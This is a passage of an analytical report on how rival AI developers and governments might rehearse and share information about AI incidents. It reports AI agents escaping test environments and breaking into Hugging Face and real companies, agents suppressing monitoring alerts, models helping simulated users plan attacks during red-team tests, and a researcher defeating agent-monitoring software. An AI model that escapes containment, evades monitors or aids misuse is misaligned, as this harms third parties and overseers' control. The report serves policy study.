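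Like the veterans of the missile crisis, retired officers can speak freely, but what they learn has to reach someone still in command. A retired general may brief his successors, write an article, or keep the lesson to himself, and researchers would find it hard to tell which he did. A company would face a similar choice between sending former employees or outside advisers, who would be franker, and sending the people on duty, who would use what they learned.

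### Who learned, and how long it lasted

The lessons of Vigilant Eagle could be applied most directly, because the players were the pilots and controllers who would have dealt with a real hijacking. But military officers change jobs every few years, so by 2017 most of the people who had flown or directed the 2013 exercise had probably moved on, and no new exercise had trained their replacements. Serving officials took part in the cyber games, but neither government was eager to talk about them. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the State Department would say only that it was "engaging broadly" with China on cyber issues.

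A standing channel can outlast an exercise. War on the Rocks (2026) recounts that in 2013 the United States and Russia extended their Cold War nuclear risk centres to cover cyber crises. On 31 October 2016, more than two years after Vigilant Eagle stopped, President Obama used the hotline to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. A phone line costs little to maintain and produces no embarrassing newspaper photographs, which may be why it survives when joint flights don't.

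But a hotline is useful only if the other side answers. China suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Chinese officials also didn't take American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023. The two countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023 but have used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report.

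AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites an article in which Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes the silence to how China's government works. She says officials there don't want to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". An American who didn't know this could easily have taken the silence for guilt or contempt, just as B takes A's silence for a cover-up. A joint exercise could have revealed this beforehand if the Chinese players had behaved as they would in reality and left the phone unanswered. The Americans might then have planned for a delay, though the exercise couldn't have made anyone answer sooner.

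Companies are more likely to fall out over lawsuits or recruited staff than annexed territory, but a single angry executive could still cancel next year's exercise. A and B would therefore do well to aim for results that remain useful if the exercises stop, such as a phone number that both have tested in the middle of the night and a written list of what the caller will be asked.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

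In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The idea had a history in unofficial, or Track II, talks. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened such a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. According to AsiaOne, two of its participants published proposals shortly before the summit. One of them, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, called for a military hotline so that each government could tell the other when an AI system's strange behaviour was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise each country could use the phrase to justify a different amount of machine autonomy. Neither government publicly endorsed the proposals.

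The U.S. and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports another round in September 2026. After the presidents met in Washington, both sides announced the incident channel and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The White House uses the term "super intelligence", while Beijing uses "AI". The Chinese government said the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", so misuse by outsiders is at least on the agenda.

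The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Presidents Trump and Xi then met for about an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

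The next day Trump told reporters he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Bessent's version, the rule against autonomous AI applies to "major" military actions, and the governments haven't publicly said which actions are major, the problem Jiang had warned about.

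There seems to be no public report of a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. The presidents may have counted their own conversation as the promised exchange. There is also no sign of a plan to rehearse the channel, although the two countries' defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2–3 November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

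A rehearsal would quickly expose several gaps in the channel. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an incident and "who sits at each end". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who co-wrote the September proposals, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. If a criminal used an American model to attack a Chinese hospital, that would count as a deliberate attack, but each government would have to persuade the other that it had not ordered it.

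A phone call alone wouldn't be very convincing. Suppose an AI agent running on a Chinese company's computers breaks into an American hospital network, and Beijing calls to say nobody authorised it. A government that had ordered the attack might well make the same call, but it would be much less willing to hand over the agent's logs and let American technicians see the agent shut down. The two governments should therefore agree in advance what evidence goes with the call.

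During a crisis, it could take days to decide which logs a company may give a foreign government. A rehearsal would show who has to approve the release and whether they do. As in the hijacked airliner exercise, the players should run the scenario in both directions, with a Chinese AI agent in an American hospital one day and an American agent in a Chinese hospital the next. Officials who find it easy to demand logs may find it harder to hand them over.

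Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Information would have to travel from a developer's engineers to their government, then to the other government, and perhaps on to a developer there. If only diplomats took part in the rehearsal, they would test communication between the governments and assume that communication between each government and its developers worked.

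## What exercises have AI developers taken part in?

AI companies and the US government rehearsed their side of that communication twice in 2024, and OpenAI took part in at least the first exercise. In most other published exercises about AI crises, the players have been officials and researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic worked directly with each other in 2025, but they tested models and didn't rehearse decisions.

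### Two exercises with the US government

CISA, the US cyber agency, held the first exercise on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from companies and governments spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI system, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reports that 15 companies took part and that the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Department worked with CISA on the exercise. The cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand watched.

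The two articles name eight of the companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Palantir, IBM, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. Only OpenAI among them makes most of its money from the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google may have been among the seven unnamed companies, but judging by the companies named, OpenAI was practising more with suppliers, business partners and security firms than with its closest competitors.

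CISA kept the scenario secret at the time and has since put scenario documents online. Clayton Romans, who helped run the agency's partnership with industry, told Axios that the exercise dealt with "threats we are seeing now". He also told CyberScoop that an AI incident could mean an attack on an AI system itself. A and B face a different problem, because their criminals are paying customers who haven't broken into anything.

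In its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, CISA wanted to learn what information participants could share, how companies respond to an incident that unfolds in stages, and where their plans fall short. None of the objectives concerns what the companies believe about one another, and CISA doesn't appear to have asked them about this.

Still, some results of the first exercise would be useful to A and B. Romans said it helped CISA work out whom to call at each company, and the companies work out whom to call in government. He also wanted companies new to CISA's partnership to agree on a common vocabulary with the older members. If A and B had done that, they might have discovered early that they mean different things by "suspend".

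In the second exercise, AI companies tested a draft of CISA's playbook for AI security incidents, together with critical infrastructure operators that were starting to use AI. Standard emergency planning works well for this kind of exercise.

Both exercises put the government between the companies. If companies A and B each report to CISA, and CISA passes on what it hears, B has less reason to take A's silence for a cover-up, because it can ask CISA whether A has reported anything. But A still has to decide whether to report, and that may depend on whether it expects B to do the same. An exercise that tests only communication between each company and CISA wouldn't show how A makes that decision.

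Asking participants about their beliefs before and after an exercise would have taken a few minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked 89 people at an event at Harvard, before and after it, for their probability of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Afterwards 29 people gave a higher probability and 6 a lower one, and the average rose by 6 percentage points. Nobody knows the true probability, so the survey could show that people's beliefs had changed but not that they had become more accurate.

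### Officials facing two developers

Three exercises in Europe come closer to A and B's scenario, but the developers did not take part. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes these sessions, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, a research institute, developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

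In the first turn, criminals are using a frontier model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it, so ministers have some power over the company. Using that power means admitting that they backed a dangerous product.

In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The ministers' power over FlowGPT's developer is now of little use, because the criminals can switch models. This turn illustrates the earlier calculation about two companies' safeguards.

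No one in the room could say what FlowGPT's developer would do next. It might keep its safeguards or, if it had a marginal-risk clause like OpenAI's, relax them on the grounds that they no longer achieved much. It might also have known about the competitor's plans for weeks. A version for developers could assign FlowGPT to staff from developer A and the open model to staff from developer B. The scenario would have to start before the open model is released, because B can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Starting then would let the two teams rehearse the most useful conversation, in which A asks B to wait.

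The officials had no independent way to assess FlowGPT, so they relied on the company's own account of the risks, which it had reasons to make reassuring. They wanted the government to have its own technical experts, and suggested using public funding and contracts to get more information from developers. They also spent a lot of time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. A and B could waste a day in the same way if they hadn't agreed beforehand how many suspicious accounts justify a phone call.

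Shamir and colleagues mainly report what the officials discussed and which preparations they thought most urgent. Even a questionnaire would have measured what governments believe about developers, not what developers believe about each other.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises in the United States are less similar to A and B's case. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario in which the players advise the president as members of the National Security Council. A cyberattack of unknown origin has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participant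 list has no category for developers' staff.

The players' goals in the first week depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they wanted to head off a Chinese move against Taiwan, but they needed China's help to stop a rogue AI from spreading, and they couldn't easily do both. So they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting power and water systems. A and B should do the same. For example, A loses nothing by preserving the logs of its four suspicious accounts, whatever it thinks of B.

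The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a similar exercise held in Washington in April 2025. The scenario began with a possible loss of control over an AI at a frontier developer, but the participants played US government bodies and foreign states.

### Playing the developers

In Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race, two of the four teams play technology companies developing AI and the other two play governments. In each turn, a team chooses up to two actions of any kind, such as lobbying for a law or stealing a rival's research. It also decides how to spend its research effort on a "technology tree" that shows which advances depend on which others. All the teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out the results. A team can ask the facilitator to keep its choices secret. In the version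 that most groups played, each team has its own conditions for winning, and in some outcomes everybody loses.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their findings on almost 200 hours of play in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Four of the games were for groups from AI companies. In games like these, an existing group arranged for its own members to play, usually 8 to 12 of them, so one company's staff probably filled all four teams. When the players running one developer stole from another, both sides would then have been colleagues in real life.

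This can still be useful to a company. A's security team might play B as reckless while A's policy team plays it as cautious, and the two teams would learn that they disagree. But only someone from B could tell them who is right. Staff from competing developers are more likely to have met in the five games at conferences, which had 20 to 60 players who didn't know one another beforehand. All five conferences belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk, and the players weren't there to represent their employers.

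The companies in the game usually ended up racing. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI, the most advanced technology in the game, at about the same time. American companies sided with the US government and Chinese companies with China's, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Teams usually cooperated only when a government made them, for example by nationalising a company. The game fits misuse better than the race models do, because several developers can have a dangerous model at once.

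Theft was also among the most common events in the game. Teams regularly stole rivals' research secrets or model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and account checks. So when A estimates how dangerous B's model is in the wrong hands, it should consider how well B protects the weights as well as how well B screens its customers. A could easily overlook B's security if it judged B only by using B's public product.

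These findings are the facilitators' own recollections. Gruetzemacher and colleagues said that separate work, due in 2024, would use participants' evaluations to study the game's impact. Such a study could show whether playing changes what people think about AI, but staff from actual rival developers would have to play together to show whether the game corrects their views of one another.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, runs its own tabletop game. Players act out a period of very fast AI progress in roles such as the US president, the head of the leading AI company or the AI systems themselves. The roles needn't match the players' jobs, so an engineer at an AI developer might play the president. That would show how the engineer expects politicians to behave, but it would reveal little about how their employer would act.

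### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the joint evaluation of June and early July 2025, Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's main misuse test was largely automated. A version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual tendency to refuse played the user. It invented a situation based on one of about 250 short instructions, then conversed with the model under test, often for dozens of messages. Claude then scored each conversation on how far the model had cooperated with misuse, almost always without being able to tell which model it was reading. Bowman and colleagues averaged the scores over roughly 1,250 conversations.

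GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks, make bombs and drugs, and develop spyware when the instructions at the start of the conversation encouraged it. A direct request was usually enough, though sometimes the user had to try several times or offer a thin excuse, such as doing research. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, but it tended to help less and to need a more elaborate excuse. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most cautious. o3 also refused more harmless requests than the others, in about 4% of these deliberately extreme scenarios.

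Anthropic also used a second automated tester, which had 50 attempts at each model and no prepared scenarios. It got harmful help from all six models, and this time o3 did no better than the Claude models. OpenAI found that the Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. Because the ranking changed somewhat from test to test, a developer that had run only one of them could have misjudged which company's models were easier to misuse.

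The test methods could also mislead the testers. Anthropic had built its test setup around Claude, and OpenAI's models struggled with how it made them use software tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations, although Bowman and colleagues don't think this changed the misuse results much. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the first scores underrated the Claude models, which matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader.

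The companies exchanged results before publishing, so each could catch some of the other's errors. Anthropic said the purpose was to reduce the chance of "major misunderstandings" in how either company had used the other's models. The exchange partly served as a debrief, because the people who knew each model best could object before anyone else formed an opinion of it.

It is less clear whether the tests corrected anyone's beliefs. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 surprised Anthropic's researchers, while OpenAI said that the misuse findings broadly matched work it was already doing. If both statements are right, the tests moved Anthropic closer to what OpenAI already knew. But OpenAI had a reason to say it wasn't surprised, because a company looks better if it already knew its own weak points. Next time, before running any tests, each team could write down the scores it expects the rival's models to get.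 That would take about an hour and give the first real measurement of how wrong one developer is about another.

A test of this kind reveals things that a rehearsal can't, because B's players can only tell A what they believe about their own model, and they may be wrong. A's testers can send both companies' models the same request a thousand times and compare the answers. If A tests the version that customers use, B's staff also can't make the model behave better for a test as easily as they can behave better themselves in a rehearsal.

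However, the test doesn't cover how people behave, so A can't learn from it whether B's reviewers would spot four customers splitting up their requests, or whether B would warn anybody if they did. A rehearsal would at least show who at B decides whether to give a warning and what they worry about when deciding.

The two methods would work well together. A and B could test each other's models first, and the facilitator could then use a real finding as an inject. For example, A's testers might discover that B's model answers a type of question that A's model refuses. A's team would have to decide whether to tell B, whom to call and how much detail to give, and B's team would have to decide whether to believe a competitor. Using real findings would also keep the scenario's writers from inventing a weakness that A's staff later mistake for a fact about B. The players shouldn't see the exact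 wording that got past the model.

The results of a joint test go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, before the two companies had published their results, and said that it resisted misuse much better. Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4.1 after the exchange and reported significant progress on misuse. By the time the public read that GPT-4o would help plan an attack, the companies were already moving customers to other models. The results of an exercise about who handles a call from another developer might stay accurate for longer, since companies probably change their models more often than their chains of command.

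OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed somewhat about the effort involved. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run and thought that standard tools would make them easier. Anthropic warned that direct coordination takes a lot of organising and expected it to remain a small part of its testing. It saw more promise in publishing its tests for anyone to use. One developer could then test another's public model without its help, but the model's filters would be on, and the other developer couldn't correct the tester's mistakes before the results were published. Testing with the filters on still has some value for learning about misuse, because criminals have to get past them too.

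### One assessor and four developers

Rival developers can also let the same outsider examine all of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the non-profit access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they use those models themselves. METR was studying whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without permission, so its assessment doesn't show how well any of the four protects its models from criminals.

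The arrangement would suit studying misuse, though. Some companies privately reported incidents to METR, a neutral party, that they might not have told a competitor about. One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents, and disabled or fooled parts of it with modest effort. This tested safeguards, which the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic mostly left out. For A and B, the equivalent would be an outsider who opens accounts with both companies, behaves like the criminal group, and counts how many days each company takes to notice.

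The drawback is that A learns only what the assessor may share about B. If the assessor can say only that "at least one of the four" has a weak spot, A has reason to worry but doesn't know which one to contact.

### Rehearsing the day after

Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that by October 2026, executives at several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were privately working through what would happen after a disaster. They expected a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they thought something major would happen within six to twelve months.

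Each company appears to be planning on its own. Some headlines on republished versions of the story suggested that the companies were planning together, but nothing in Curi's report shows that they were. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company runs "preparedness exercises" in which its teams discuss a range of possible scenarios, and that it doesn't treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

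The planners also seem more concerned with politics than with the attack itself. According to Curi, they expect a public revolt and a Congress that wants to shut AI down, and they focus mostly on educating members of Congress before that happens. A company that rehearses this alone has to guess how its rivals will respond after an attack. It might assume they will blame its model, and so prepare a statement blaming theirs. If every company did this, they would all enter a real crisis expecting blame from the others, and the first hostile statement would seem to prove them right. Private exercises could therefore produce the misperception that joint exercises are supposed to correct.

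None of the companies has published the scenarios or results, so outsiders can't tell whether the players discuss their competitors. They would have good reason to, since an attacker may use tools from more than one developer. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations, including reported breaches at two banks. The security firm CrowdStrike traced it to an attacker who allegedly used AI tools built on Chinese models, including one from DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of customers. The attacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell the data.

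In this case, one criminal used two rival developers' models for different stages of the same crime, much as the group in A and B's scenario might. Anthropic could have seen from its logs that somebody was trying to sell data, but not necessarily how they had stolen it. DeepSeek may have seen nothing, because its models are open-weight and the attacker could have run one privately. For a realistic script, A and B could give A's team the theft and B's team the sale, and see how long the teams take to realise they are dealing with the same person.

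## What makes participants candid?

A's and B's teams will realise that they are dealing with the same criminal only if somebody at A tells B's team what A found in its logs, and probably also what it missed. That person has reasons to keep quiet, some of which are sound from the company's point of view. If everybody just recites the published policy, the day-long exercise won't change A's beliefs about B.

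### What a team risks by speaking

Suppose A's abuse team knows that its filters read each message separately, so a customer who splits a request into harmless-looking pieces usually gets through. An employee who admits this to B may feel embarrassed in front of a possible future employer. B's sales staff may hear about it and tell a hospital chain that A can't spot criminals. Investors may hear about it while A is raising money. If a victim later sues, the remark will help show that A knew about the weakness. It might even reveal that A broke a California law requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

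The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* makes the general point that voluntary sharing quickly loses value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. It advises against attaching a duty to report to membership in a sharing forum, because companies would then share less. This advice suits the Forum's members, since they are the companies that would have to report. They are probably right about the incentive, but companies could also use a forum without such duties to tell each other things that a regulator ought to hear.

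A team can also mislead by exaggerating. B might describe its next model as so good at writing malware that no responsible company would release anything like it, hoping to frighten A into a delay. Or B might overstate its safeguards to look responsible, and A would then trust B to deal with a criminal whom B can't see. Admissions are more believable than boasts, but a clever team can admit a small weakness that it has already fixed and say nothing about a large one.

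### Why competitors shade the truth

Economists met this problem when studying whether rival firms should share information about their costs. Earlier models assumed that firms that agreed to share would tell the truth. Amir Ziv dropped that assumption in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly: The Truth-Telling Problem* (1993). Suppose firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and each knows only its own costs. A firm with low costs will produce a lot and push the price down, so its rivals will produce less if they think its costs are low. Every firm therefore gains from appearing to have low costs, and a firm with high costs will claim to have low ones. Rivals should not believe such claims, so sharing breaks down unless firms can prove what they say or back it with something that would cost a liar more. B is in much the same position when it would like A to delay, and its warnings about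 its own model are then cheap talk.

In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modeled firms that agree to share what they know about attacks. Sharing lets the firms reach the same level of security for less money. But each firm would rather receive information than give it, so firms break the agreement unless they have some further incentive to keep it. Firms that do share also spend less on their own security, so overall security can rise or fall. If developer A expects developer B to warn it about split-up requests, A may hire fewer people to look for them.

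In an example with invented figures, A thinks an admission of its weakness has a 5% chance of leaking, which would cost A $40 million in lost customers and legal fees. It also thinks there is a 50% chance that B will respond with information worth $3 million to A. The expected loss is 0.05 × 40 = $2 million and the expected gain is 0.5 × 3 = $1.5 million, so A keeps quiet. If the chance of a leak is 2%, the expected loss falls to $0.8 million and A admits the weakness. The expected loss and gain are equal when the chance of a leak is 3.75%.

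The chance of a leak depends partly on how many people are in the room. If each listener independently has a 0.5% chance of passing the remark on, the chance of a leak is 4.9% with ten listeners and 2% with four. On these figures, A should speak in front of seven people but not eight. An organiser who invites extra observers so that more people can learn may therefore cause participants to say less.

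Lawsuits can discourage candor just as leaks can. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that someone suing A obtains the record of the exercise, which would cost A $10 million. Combined with the 2% chance of a leak, this raises A's expected loss from $0.8 million to $1.8 million, and A stops being candid again.

A's calculation also leaves out what B would gain. Suppose each company's admission is worth $3 million to the other, and speaking costs either of them $2 million in expected losses. If both speak, each gains $1 million, and if neither does, each gets nothing. If B speaks, A gains $3 million by keeping quiet but only $1 million by speaking too. If B keeps quiet, A loses $2 million by speaking. A therefore does better by keeping quiet in either case, and so does B, although both would be better off if both spoke.

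### What four developers disclosed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each had to decide whether to admit that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security testing. Although the companies had failed to contain their own models and no criminals were involved, the episode is the best recent evidence of how frank developers are about their own failures.

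In the most serious case, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a closed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Hugging Face reported the break-in before it knew who was responsible. In the other cases, the testing firm Irregular had accidentally left its test environment connected to the internet, and models that were supposed to attack invented companies attacked real ones.

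| Disclosed | Developer | What had happened beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI (Hugging Face attack) | Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Anthropic had searched its own test records |
| 4 August | OpenAI (Irregular test) | Anthropic had disclosed a similar incident |
| 5 August | Meta | The Information, a news site, had published the story that day |
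| 18 September | Google | The Wall Street Journal had asked Google about it that week |

Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to Hamit (2026) in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. Meta had learned of its case from Irregular. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, by Griffin and Metz, reports that Meta said its model had behaved much like other companies' models in "previously reported instances".

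Irregular told Google at the end of July that a Gemini model had got into three real companies in May. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google told the companies and the federal authorities. Google saw no need to tell the public, because the model had done no damage and, by Google's account, had stopped once it identified the systems as real. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) adds that Google compared the episode to a "bug bounty" programme, in which companies pay outsiders to find security holes.

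For about seven weeks, a rival that took Google's silence to mean Google's tests had gone well would have been wrong. Perhaps no rival assumed this, since the companies knew they used the same testing firm. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Irregular said it had told the relevant developers in late July. So one outside firm knew that several competitors had the same problem, but as far as the public record shows, each competitor learned of its own case privately and of the others from the news.

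The order might mean that a company loses less by making an admission after another company has made one. Anthropic came forward nine days after OpenAI, and Meta could point to both. This would lower the $40 million in the calculation above. But the attack on Hugging Face may have prompted the companies to start looking, and Irregular's notices all went out at about the same time, so the sequence could have been the same even if no company had encouraged another. Google's silence for weeks after three competitors had made the same admission is evidence against the idea.

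### Could a court obtain the records?

OpenAI later published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, commissioned an independent one, and released a framework for reporting incidents along with six previously undisclosed cases. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these cases itself, and the state had not confirmed 80 separate attacks, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta also cited OpenAI's published findings that agents inside the company had suppressed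 monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

California might have sued a company that had published nothing just as readily, though a lawyer at another developer could easily conclude from its suit against OpenAI that frankness is dangerous. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit seemed to "single out" the company for a problem that every major AI lab had found. But the attack on Hugging Face was much worse than the Irregular incidents, and California also accuses OpenAI of saying too little. State lawyers claim that it answered their subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

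The ordinary rules already cover records of exercises, so the lawsuit doesn't create a new right to see them. In a California civil case, each side can demand documents relevant to the dispute unless a legal privilege protects them. The attorney general can also demand documents before suing. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

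If OpenAI and a competitor had rehearsed the escape of an AI agent, notes of what OpenAI's staff said about monitoring would almost certainly be relevant to the case. Notes from an exercise about criminals with paid accounts would be less relevant to the state's complaint. But Bonta also claims that OpenAI's culture put growth before safety, and a player's remark that "we'd release it anyway" would fit that claim whatever the scenario was. The state could also subpoena the competitor's copy of the notes. OpenAI has told a reporter that it runs "preparedness exercises", so the state's lawyers know what to ask for. Nobody seems to have tested any of this, and no court has yet ruled on California's claims.

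Companies sometimes have their lawyers commission sensitive reports so that privilege will cover them, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons even if nobody had sued. An after-action report seems open to the same objection, because companies write it to improve their procedures. A company that shows a privileged document to a competitor will also often lose the privilege.

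A and B can't shred the notes either once they expect a lawsuit. Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI in the summer to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face breach, and it agreed, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*. The organisers could take no notes, but then there would be no after-action report, and lawyers could still question the people who were there.

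Lawsuits over misuse come closer to A and B's scenario. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school, accusing it of failing to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. A and B would be rehearsing the same decision, when to tell the police about a customer. Suppose the players conclude that A ought to call the police sooner, A changes nothing, and six months later somebody gets hurt. The after-action report would then show that A knew it should have called sooner. A can avoid this by acting promptly on what it learns or, with less work, by not holding the exercise.

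Rivals may also be sued together. *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, an article in the Russian trade publication Sostav, reports that days before California sued OpenAI, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX and demanded a halt to further AI development. Lawyers in a case like that could compare one developer's notes of an exercise with another's.

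A record that contradicted the company's public statements would be the most damaging, since California claims that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. A company has less to fear if its staff's private remarks match its public statements. So the companies whose frankness would do the most to correct a rival's beliefs have the strongest reasons to avoid it.

### How pilots and nuclear operators came to report

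In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually escape a fine or suspension, even if the FAA hears of the violation from somebody else. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. NASA removes names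 and other identifying details before it releases a report, and returns the part with the pilot's name to the pilot as proof of filing.

NASA has received more than two million reports and has used them to issue thousands of alerts about hazards such as confusing charts. Nobody can say how many crashes this has prevented. The number of reports doesn't show how common a mistake is either, because pilots choose what to report, and those who fear for their licences have more reason to report.

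After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to have their plants inspected by peers. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant roughly every two years, watch the operators at work and grade them. INPO keeps the grades from the public but discusses them with the industry's chief executives, and the grades affect the companies' insurance premiums. Joseph Rees described the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the companies' fear that one more bad accident at any plant would put them all out of business.

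Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to one or two a decade later. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same years. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote the company a scathing letter, and the company's top executives left. Criticism from other companies seems to have worked better with a regulator behind it.

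A 1992 federal appeals court ruling has helped to keep INPO's work confidential. The industry had voluntarily given the Commission some of INPO's reports on mishaps, and when a campaign group sued to see them, the court ruled that the Commission could withhold them. The ruling protects a company from requests for the government's files, but not from somebody who sues the company itself.

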